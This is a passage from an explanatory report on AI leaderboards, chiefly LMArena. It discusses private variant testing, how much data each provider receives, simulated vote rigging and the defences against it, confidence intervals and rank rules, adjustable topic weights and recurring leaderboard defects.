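LMArena also argued that the audit had confused luck with real differences between variants. In its view, if one variant is better, the developer should release it, and helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. If the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and each score has a standard error of 6.3, the best score will be about 25 points above the average variant's true strength. About 21 of those points come from a better model and 4 from luck.

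Those 21 points measure how well the model wins votes on Arena, which may not carry over to other uses. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable position for a chatbot used mainly for conversation, but it is less convincing for a model that a company will use to write code or search documents.

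Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. They also submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

| Submission | Scores | Gap in points | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 and 1052 | 17 | 4 |
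| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 and 1059 | 38 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence that their ranks differed for any reason but chance. That is correct, but it does not refute the audit's argument that a developer can benefit from chance. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have moved up four places.

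The 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. The paper calls these scores the "extreme ends" of what the two versions obtained, so a typical gap may have been smaller.

The 30-place gap between the two Llama 4 Mavericks probably came mostly from the way Meta had customised the experimental one. Luck would add only about 13 points to the score of the best of 27 equally good variants, and in the Aya experiment even a 38-point difference spanned only nine models. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what Meta's 27 variants scored, or whether the experimental Maverick was the best of them.

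### What developers learn from Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers more data on what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had appeared in:

| Provider or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All closed models together | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
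| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8%, and gave 40.9% as the correct share for open models. The figures differ mostly because LMArena's includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, which are a separate category in the audit. The audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

The shares depend partly on how often Arena selects each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the battles in the audit's sample, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest labs often have several of these models.

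A developer can also get more data by testing more variants. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers who host their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for the data, and could get only 20% of it under the policy at the time.

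Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. In 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models, an average of about 20% of prompts were exact or close duplicates within the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to find out how much such data could help. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

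| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the improvement was specific to prompts like those on Arena.

LMArena replied that the result does not show what would happen on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test marked by a language model rather than by human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, and it might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. Such training could improve a model's scores from GPT-4o, which marks ArenaHard, more than its scores from human voters.

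MMLU is also a weak check on whether the improvement was specific to Arena. Training on chat requests probably would not raise a model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, even if it made the model better at chat in general. Testing on requests from another chat service would have been more informative. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it does not measure how many places a developer could gain on the leaderboard.

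### The "preliminary" tag

In its reply to the audit, LMArena announced a rule to limit the effect of lucky scores. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. By the audit's counts, this rule would have covered Meta but not Google, which had tested exactly ten.

Arena introduced a broader version of this rule on 18 September 2025. If a model is tested anonymously and then released, Arena now labels its score "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. The rule applies even if the developer tested only one version. Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

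New votes reduce the excess because they were not used to select the variant. If a variant's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, and Arena keeps those votes in the calculation, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 6 points, and 27,000 reduce it to 1 point. LMArena was right that the excess tends towards zero, but it is largest just after a model's release, when the model gets the most attention.

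Arena considers a score stable after at least 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high. LMArena had assumed at least 3,000 votes in its technical reply.

The tag shows that the score may change, but not whether the developer tested one version or 27. Arena shares private results only with the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it always completes the test and publishes the score. Arena confirms in its help guide that developers still test different numbers of variants and that only released models join the leaderboard. LMArena had defended listing only released models by saying that people should be able to use any model on the leaderboard and check its results.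 This is a good reason not to rank unreleased models, but Arena could still publish how many variants each developer tested. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish all the scores.

Arena's current policy has stricter rules for cases like Llama 4. A developer who wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The developer must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days.

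In April 2026, Arena's rules still let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A developer could have used one to ask for longer or friendlier answers than its ordinary customers would get. The current policy does not include this permission.

Outsiders may also find it harder to audit Arena now. In mid-2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its current policy it promises only "a fraction" of the data.

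### How many votes it takes to move a model

Arena's scores also depend on honest voting. Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change a ranking. Both teams told Arena about the problem in 2024. They ran their simulations on about 1.7 million old votes, so the simulations did not affect the real leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. A thousand votes is about a quarter of Arena's daily average in its first two years.

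| Move in the simulation | Dishonest votes needed |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 |
| 4th to 3rd | 1,236 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 |

Lower-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes. The table counts only votes in battles that included the chosen model. Since Arena picks the models for each battle, a manipulator would have to enter many more prompts than the table shows. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place would take about 206,000 prompts.

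Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that dishonest votes can raise a model's rank even in battles that don't include it, because all the scores are calculated together. With 20,000 votes across all battles, they raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four places when they manipulated only battles that included the chosen model. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

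Most of the models in Min and colleagues' main simulations ranked well below the top, so a gain of ten places might move a model from 92nd to 82nd, which few visitors would notice. But the other study found that a few hundred votes could change the leader when the top two models were close.

Neither study found evidence of actual manipulation. Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts. Singh and colleagues did not investigate the question, because they lacked the raw voting data.

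### Defences against dishonest votes

Arena had some defences before the two studies and has added others since:

| Period | Defence |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Bot protection, limits on votes from one internet address, and checks for suspicious users |
| Early 2025 | reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from automated programs, and work on user logins |
| July 2025 | Better detection of prompts that ask a model to identify itself (under 4% of votes), and the cap on repeated prompts |
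| September 2025 | A filter that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters across all votes |

Most of these defences make manipulation harder but not impossible. If Arena allowed 50 prompts per account, for example, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first would require 4,120 accounts. Logins make each account harder to create, but the loss of anonymity could also change who votes and what they ask.

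Filters for unusual voters can also remove honest votes. The study of the 5th-to-1st move tested a filter that compared each user's votes with the normal pattern and flagged anyone whose votes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest users. Those users might have unusual needs, like specialists who prefer a model that most users dislike.

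Min and colleagues tested a filter that deleted a vote whenever the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning according to the existing scores. The most effective manipulation still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also distort honest results, because it deletes these upsets but keeps the expected wins, which would make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

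Another proposal was to publish slightly inaccurate scores. A manipulator can use the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters, and small errors in that ranking would make the imitation easier to detect. Larger errors worked better but also changed the order of the models, so honest visitors would see a less accurate leaderboard. There is no sign that Arena has adopted this.

When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed only slightly, although leaderboards with fewer votes were likely to shift more. Arena has not published how many votes it removes for unusual voting. It described the September filter as a way to remove arbitrary votes, so the filter is not evidence that Arena had caught anyone manipulating the results.

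Private testing may make manipulation easier. Singh and colleagues noted that Arena tells developers their model's code name and when its test begins. A developer also knows its own model's answers better than anyone else, so anonymity gives Arena's votes the least protection against the company with the most to gain from manipulating them.

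## Showing uncertainty next to a rank

Chance affects the scores even if every vote is honest and every developer submits only one version of a model. A leaderboard sorted by score gives each model its own position, whether the next model is ten points behind or a tenth of a point. An interval beside the score helps readers judge which gaps could be due to chance, but it is easy to misread.

### Testing the difference between two models

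Suppose model A solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and model B solves 360 (72%). The usual 95% confidence interval for a score $p$ on $n$ tasks is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 66.0% to 74.0% for A and 68.1% to 75.9% for B, or about 4 points either way.

A common shortcut is to check whether the intervals overlap. If they don't, the difference is probably real. But overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal. When two scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is smaller than the sum of their separate margins, because both errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions. With margins of about 4 points each, it is

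$$\sqrt{4.0^2 + 3.9^2} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

A gap of 6 points would therefore be statistically significant, even though the intervals would overlap until the gap reached about 8 points. In 1995, the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and Michael Healy proposed drawing narrower intervals, about 1.39 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, so that two intervals of equal width just touch when the difference becomes significant at the 5% level.

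In the dispute over the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, LMArena checked whether the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, which is a shortcut for testing the difference between their scores. Testing the difference directly leads to the same conclusion in this case.

These calculations treat the scores as independent, but most benchmarks give every model the same tasks. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. The two cases below have identical scores, 70% for A and 72% for B:

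| | Solved only by B | Solved only by A | B's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly succeed on the same tasks | 14 | 4 | 2 points (0.3 to 3.7) |
| The models often succeed on different tasks | 60 | 50 | 2 points (−2.1 to 6.1) |

If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 60 to 50 about 39%. So B is probably better in the first case, but the second is only weak evidence that it is. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the scores or their separate intervals. They need each model's result on every task, or an operator who runs the comparison for them.

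### Arena's rank rule and its ties

Arena used to build uncertainty into the rank itself. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval was above its own. In Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automatic copy of Arena's table from June 2025, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI share third place with scores from 1422 to 1428.

Arena replaced this rule in a post dated 14 November 2025 (LMArena, 2026). According to Arena's *Ranking method*, every model now has a unique "raw rank" based on its score alone, shown beside a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. The best rank is calculated by the old rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above the model's lower bound.

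The first five rows of the text table that Arena published on 18 November 2026 show how the two rules differ:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank under the old rule | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 1516–1536 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 1517–1527 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 1505–1517 | 1 | 3 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | 3 | 4 | 3–10 |
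| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 3 | 5 | 3–10 |

Under the old rule, Muse Wonder would share first place with the two Gemini models, because no model's interval is entirely above its own. The two Claude models would share third, because both Gemini intervals are entirely above theirs.

The old rule can separate models that are too close to distinguish and tie models that probably differ. It would place Muse Wonder first and Claude Opus 5.5 third, although they are only 4 points apart and their intervals overlap. It would also tie Muse Wonder with Gemini 4 Argon for first place, but Argon is probably better, because a direct test of their 11-point gap gives a margin of error of about 8 points.

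The old rule also favoured models with few votes, because their wide intervals make it harder for rivals to be clearly better. In the same table, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1485 points from 3,995 votes, and a Google model has 1487 points from 132,181 votes. The old rule would rank Kimi 9th and the Google model 13th, whereas their raw ranks are 24th and 21st.

Arena says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too loose. Gemini 4 Carbon could rank as low as third and Claude Opus 5.5 as high as third, so their spreads overlap. But Gemini's whole score interval is above Claude's, so the two shouldn't count as tied.

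The raw rank is simpler to read than the old one, and it always puts a single model first, even when the evidence is weak. In another table, Arena ranks a Google model first with 1544 ± 19 points from 1,022 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 13. The old rank number showed ties, so they were still visible in a screenshot of the first few columns. Readers now have to check a separate column for them.

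The table on Arena's text page of 22 November 2026 has columns for score, cost per task and price, but none for the interval or the rank spread. The summary at the top lists Gemini 4 Carbon as "7 points above rank 2". If the intervals were as wide as they had been four days earlier, the margin of error on that lead was about 11 points. For prompts about software and IT services, Arena's summary gives the same model a 1-point lead, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.1%.

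### How votes determine the width of an interval

For a model that faces opponents of similar strength, Arena's 95% interval is roughly

$$\pm \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

where $n$ is its number of votes. This gives 10.4 points for Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,273 votes and 4.7 for Gemini 4 Argon's 20,779, close to the published 10 and 5. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes. To establish a 7-point lead, two models would need about 19,000 votes each. A 1-point lead would take about 930,000 each, while the software and IT category has 3.1 million votes for 427 models. Arena is therefore unlikely ever to settle which of two such close models is better.

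Until July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals by bootstrapping. The software drew thousands of recorded votes at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every score. It did this many times and measured how much the scores varied. On 23 July 2025, Arena replaced this method with a formula based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many observations vary. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals, but the formula needs far less computing. *Arena-Rank*, the code LMArena later published, runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version. Anyone with the votes can use it to calculate the scores and their intervals.

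The weighting scheme that Arena introduced on the same day, which reduces the influence of common kinds of battles, had a larger effect on the ranks. Unequal weights make a sample less informative. Suppose that a score is the average of results against two opponents, with 900 votes against one and 100 against the other. If both opponents count equally, each vote against the second has nine times the weight of a vote against the first. The effective number of votes is

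$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = 360$$

where $w$ is the weight of each vote. The interval is then about 1.7 times as wide as with 1,000 equally weighted votes. Arena told readers to expect more ties as a result, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for vision. Because ranks still depended on overlapping intervals, a model could move up that day without winning a single extra vote.

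### Confidence intervals for ranks

Rankings of schools and hospitals had the same problem before AI leaderboards existed. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Goldstein and the statistician David Spiegelhalter examined official comparisons of exam results and medical outcomes. The margins of error were often too large to separate one institution from another, so a school's exact rank meant little. They also argued that a fair comparison must account for differences in the pupils a school admits or the patients a hospital treats, and that readers should interpret even an adjusted table cautiously.

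A rank is harder to estimate than a score because it depends on every other competitor's score too. The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm (2024) developed a method for this in *Inference for Ranks*. To find the possible ranks of one competitor among $J$, they test its difference from each of the others:

- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of competitors that are significantly better.
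- The worst possible rank is $J$ minus the number that are significantly worse.

Arena's rank spread has the same structure, but Mogstad and colleagues test the differences directly and correct for the number of tests. The correction matters because some large gaps will appear by chance among hundreds of comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced Arena's method, addressed this with intervals designed to contain all the true scores at once, with 95% probability. The intervals in the November 2026 table are much narrower. Their widths fit the formula for a separate 95% interval for each model. With 427 models, about 21 such intervals would miss the true score on average.

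Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion about Muse Wonder, which scores 11 points below Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who had planned to compare only these two models could conclude that Argon is better, since the margin of error is about 8 points. Finding Muse Wonder's rank requires comparing it with all 426 other models. The simplest correction for that many tests raises the margin of error to about 15 points, so Muse Wonder might still be first. Arena's requirement that intervals not overlap is stricter than a single test but less strict than this correction.

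Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to rankings of countries by pupils' test scores and of American areas by social mobility. The conclusions about which countries did best and worst changed little. The ranking of the 50 most populous areas was also fairly precise, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every area. The same probably happens on leaderboards, because adding models fills the gaps between scores. In the November table, the two leaders each have a range of three places, while the model in 265th place, with 819 votes, could rank anywhere from 225th to 295th.

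### How few votes can change the leader

Another way to judge a ranking is to ask how many votes would have to change to produce a new leader. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, did this for seven sets of paired comparisons, five of AI models and two of sports results. They estimated how much each result affected the gap between the top two competitors, then deleted or reversed the most influential results and recalculated the scores to confirm that the leader had changed.

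| Dataset | Comparisons | Deletions needed to change the leader | Reversals needed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 55k | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Chatbot Arena LLM Judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |

On the four Arena datasets, changing well under 1% of the votes was enough to change the leader, although WebDev Arena needed more than that when votes were only deleted. MT-Bench, which uses expert judges, was more stable. Adding new votes was less effective. Nine added votes changed the leader of Arena 55k, but adding votes within the 5% limit never changed the leader of the vision, WebDev or MT-Bench data.

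If three reversed votes can change the leader on Arena 55k, the top two models were practically tied, and a confidence interval would already show this. The dataset covers 64 models, so each took part in about 1,800 battles on average. Over that many evenly matched battles, a model's number of wins typically varies by about 21 through luck alone. The changes were the most damaging ones the researchers could find. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall order, and even 30 carefully chosen reversals changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models.

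Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested whether intervals make a ranking harder to overturn. They required the lower model to move far enough ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as swapping the ranks alone. In Arena 55k, one reversed vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and 12 were enough to separate their intervals. An operator that waits for separate intervals before announcing a new leader is much safer from small errors, but not from someone who can choose which votes to change. The interval formula assumes the votes are a fair sample, so intervals cannot be used to detect the kind of vote rigging described in the previous section.

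Removing a whole model had wider effects. When the researchers deleted the most influential model in Arena 55k, and with it 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank and one moved ten places. This supports the concern about retired models, but only if an operator discards their votes instead of just hiding their rows.

### Why the top of a table is the least reliable part

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers a source of error that more votes or questions would not remove. The researchers analyzed more than 4,000 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores from six benchmarks. They tested several statistical descriptions of how the models answered individual questions, and preferred one that gives each model a general ability, which affects all six benchmarks, and a separate ability for each benchmark. They estimated these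 abilities while allowing for the model's size, its type of training and who contributed it.

They then ranked the models by general ability and compared the result with the leaderboard. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, was 0.66, which means about 17% of all pairs of models changed order. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. Of the models in the lowest 1%, 64% stayed there.

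A correlation of 0.86 would not by itself explain such a large change at the top. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, nearly half of the top 1% would stay in the top 1%. The leading models therefore probably had something in common that raised their leaderboard average more than their general ability. One possible reason is training for a particular benchmark. In the study's estimates, training models to follow instructions in a chat format greatly increased the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but did not increase general ability. Another possible reason is repeated merging, which the leaderboard's maintainers suspected of inflating scores.

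However, the adjusted ranking leaves out skills that matter on only one benchmark, so it is not simply the correct ranking. A user may need those skills. For example, someone who wants a model that follows detailed instructions has good reason to care about its IFEval score. The study is strong evidence that first place on this leaderboard depended on how the operator combined the scores, but weaker evidence that the top models did not deserve their positions.

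Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions were related in ways that the models' abilities did not explain. A benchmark with groups of similar questions provides less information than one with the same number of unrelated questions, so the standard interval is too narrow. For example, a benchmark might have 500 tasks from 12 software projects, or about 42 per project. If results within a project have a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about 1 + 41 × 0.05, or 3 times what the standard formula gives, and the margin of error rises from 4 points to about 7.

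### What intervals leave out

An interval accounts for chance in which questions or votes were drawn, but not for errors that push a score in the same direction every time. If training on the test questions raises a model's score by 5 points, adding more questions from the same source only narrows the interval around the wrong value. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, a score of 88% has a margin of error of only 0.6 points, so the interval would exclude the model's true ability and make the inflated score look more certain.

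An interval also leaves out the effects of selective reporting, the scoring method and the choice of tasks. B's two-point lead in the example above might hold for repairing Python code but not for Java, and a paired test on Python tasks would not show this.

An operator can check for some of these errors by comparing results on public and private questions or recalculating the ranking with different tasks and weights. The results will often vary more than the published intervals suggest.

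### How people read intervals

Experts misread intervals too. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Sarah Belia and colleagues asked published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a graph until two averages were just significantly different at the 5% level. Many of the 473 participants moved the 95% intervals until they roughly touched, which is too strict for independent groups. Many also overlooked whether both sets of results came from the same people. On a leaderboard, the second mistake would mean treating the two paired cases above as the same.

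Intervals can also make a small difference look large. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) showed some people a treatment's results with confidence intervals for the averages, and showed others the results with wider intervals for how much individual results varied. People who saw the confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it.

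Neither experiment used a ranked table, so neither shows whether readers understand joint ranks better than a rank spread or a plus-or-minus figure. But the second mistake would be easy to make on Arena. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 19 points, which predicts that people would prefer Gemini's answer about 53% of the time. Because the two models' intervals do not overlap, a reader could wrongly conclude that Gemini nearly always gives the better answer.

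## Proposals for disclosure and for rankings that readers can set

An operator that publishes honest margins of error still decides which prompts count and which entries visitors see first. Some researchers want to let readers make some of these choices, and others want operators to disclose more about how they make them.

### A leaderboard with adjustable weights

Jung and colleagues found that different models lead on different topics in Arena's data, then used the same 135,634 votes to build a leaderboard that lets readers choose the topics. A language model described each prompt's topic in a few words, and software grouped similar descriptions into 400 narrow topics. A more capable model arranged these into 53 broader topics and eight top-level ones. The researchers checked the result by hand and moved 13% of the narrow topics.

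The left side of the screen shows the topics as a tree. Readers can select the topics they need, leave out narrower ones that don't apply, and give some more weight than others. They can also open example prompts, since a topic's name may not make its contents clear. The right side ranks the models by win rate on the selected topics and updates after every change. Each model has a coloured cell for each topic. Readers can point at a cell to see its margin of error or click it to read the prompts behind it.

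The researchers tried the interface with ten people who had worked with AI models professionally or in research, including a security consultant and a data analyst who assessed credit. In a 45-minute video call, each participant thought aloud while choosing the best of ten models for a particular use, such as a customer-service chatbot.

Participants often found that a broad topic contained narrow ones they didn't need. One, who was choosing a model for teaching mathematics, kept the high-school and early university topics and dropped the advanced ones. Another had expected Claude Opus to do best but found that Gemini Pro beat it on the selected topics. Two participants doubled the weight of the topics that mattered most to them. The participant choosing a model for teaching mathematics instead discounted one model's poor results on comparing decimals, because students could manage those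 alone. This person did so "in my head", so the ranking on the screen did not quite match the one they used.

The study shows that people can use the controls sensibly, but not that the controls help them choose better models. It had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and participants did not test their chosen model on their own work.

The number of votes also limits how narrow a selection can be. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 53 models would have about 13 battles per narrow topic, or nine without ties. A win rate from nine battles has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. The margin would be about 12 points for the 53 broader topics. One participant saw a Kimi model with a 100% win rate on a mathematics topic and rightly ignored it because the sample was small. Five wins out of five, for example, would be compatible with a true win rate as low as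 48%. Another participant added related topics until there were enough votes.

Weighting topics differently does not help if the votes measure the wrong thing. Someone building a mathematics tutor needs correct answers, but Arena's voters sometimes preferred wrong ones. Jung and colleagues suggest that readers could eventually choose both a weight and a measure for each topic, such as correctness for mathematics. An operator would then need to grade the answers, because the votes record only preferences.

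### Choosing weights to favour a model

The main objection to adjustable weights is that a developer could try combinations until its own model came first, then publish that view. Four invented models show how far this can go:

| Model | Writing score | Coding score | Weight on writing that puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60 | 50 | more than 60% |
| L | 56 | 56 | between 40% and 60% |
| M | 50 | 60 | less than 40% |
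| N | 58 | 51 | none |

Three of the four models can rank first. N cannot, even though no other model beats it at both writing and coding, because some other model has a higher average at every weighting. Adjustable weights therefore let many models rank first when there are more than two topics, but not every model. In the *BenchScope* test, 23 models ranked first under random weights for only six benchmarks.

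Chance also makes it easier for a developer to find a topic that its model leads. If all 53 models in Jung and colleagues' data were equally good, each would lead seven or eight of the 400 narrow topics on average by luck. A developer could advertise first place in one of those topics even though its model was no better than the others.

An operator could publish a few fixed presets, such as "customer service" or "teaching", and give official rank numbers only for those. Arena's categories already work roughly like this. The operator would again decide what counts, but readers would still have more choice than with a single default.

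For custom views, the operator could publish the settings with the ranking. Readers could then change a weight and see whether the same model still leads. The operator could also state the conditions under which a model leads, for example "Model K leads if writing counts for more than 60%".

A team choosing a model can also agree on the weights before looking at the ranking. One participant described starting with the capabilities the team needed, then setting priorities, and only then looking at models. The interface makes this harder because the ranking changes as the reader adjusts the weights.

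These replies are inferences from how the tool works. Jung and colleagues warn that an organisation's biases may shape its weights, and they see the tool as a way to explore rankings rather than to produce one authoritative list.

### Five reforms for Arena

Singh and colleagues proposed changes to how Arena collects and publishes results. Their audit recommended five reforms that they considered urgent. Arena described some of their recommendations as "quite constructive" in its reply, but by October 2026 it had not fully adopted any of the five:

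| Reform | Arena's policy in October 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retraction | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a model during the test | rejected |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers can test several, with no stated maximum | rejected |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Examples of reasons for retirement, but no shares | left open |
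| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments | left open |
| List every removed model | A public list of models retired from battles | partly adopted |

Publishing every score would let readers see whether the winning variant was the best of two or the best of 27, though it would not lower that variant's score. Developers would object to revealing unreleased models. Singh and colleagues partly address this by proposing quarterly reports on the previous quarter's tests, retirements and battle frequencies, since many of the tested models would be public by then. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, because it sells evaluations to them and to other companies.

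A limit on how many variants a developer can test would reduce the advantage from luck. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three equally good variants would score about 5 points too high on average, compared with 13 for the best of 27. In their introduction, Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three variants tested at the same time, but later they ask for a maximum per model launch, which is much stricter. If each test took two weeks, a developer limited to three at a time could still test 18 variants in 12 weeks. Singh and colleagues want the limit to apply to the whole company, since outsiders cannot check the size or type of a model that runs on its developer's own servers.

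Retiring equal shares of closed and open models might have changed little, because the audit found that Arena had withdrawn both at similar rates. Disclosure was more unequal, so a complete list of removed models would probably help readers more. Arena's list still leaves out models that rarely appear in battles.

For fair sampling, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to use a rule that its own researchers had published. The rule picks each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair:

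$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the estimated variance of the result. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be picked as one with 1,000. The rule also favours evenly matched pairs, whose results vary most. It would give new models plenty of battles, as Arena wants, without favouring a model just because it was popular or came from a large company.

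Arena instead aims for roughly equal chances, with some adjustments. It guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Those battles still provide evidence about the public model, but they use votes that could have gone to comparing two models readers can choose.

### Recurring defects and how to document them

Many leaderboard problems are ordinary faults. Zhao and colleagues reported problems to operators while they were studying the 1,045 leaderboards in their collection. They confirmed 476 cases, and 438 of these fell into eight types:

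| Type of defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Confusing | HELM Classic showed some models in grey without explaining why |
| Outdated | C-Eval's results on GitHub no longer matched those on its website |
| Inaccessible | A dataset was unavailable from MTEB's download page for about three months |
| Wrongly displayed | Q-Bench's main tables were misaligned for more than four months |
| Mismatched | A Polish leaderboard gave hundreds of models a size of zero parameters |
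| Missing | GAOKAO-Bench had no scores for two kinds of question |
| Duplicated | KoLA listed two models with the same name |
| Unresponsive | 135 leaderboards on Hugging Face stopped with errors |

Some of these faults could change which model appears to lead. A size filter that relied on the Polish leaderboard's figures would put large models in the smallest class. Another leaderboard, SeaEval, showed hundreds of impossible scores of −1. If an operator included such values in an average, a strong model could fall several places because of missing data.

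Operators or contributors had fixed 207 of the 476 cases, and no operator had denied that a reported defect was real. But fewer than half of the discussions the researchers opened (834 on GitHub and 651 on Hugging Face) received an answer. The catalogue is good evidence that these defects recur, but it doesn't show how often each one misleads a reader.

Zhao and colleagues propose two kinds of documentation, though they did not build or test either one. A "leaderboard card" would describe in a standard format how a leaderboard works. A "leaderboard bill of materials" would list, in a form software can read, the steps behind each ranking and the versions of the models and benchmarks. The bill of materials could have helped catch the fault in SWE-bench's open-source filter. With a dated record of which file the table came from, a program could have detected that the file was out of date.

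Neither document would help someone who sees only a screenshot of a filtered table, because both describe the leaderboard and not the settings a particular reader chose.

### How much the ranking method matters

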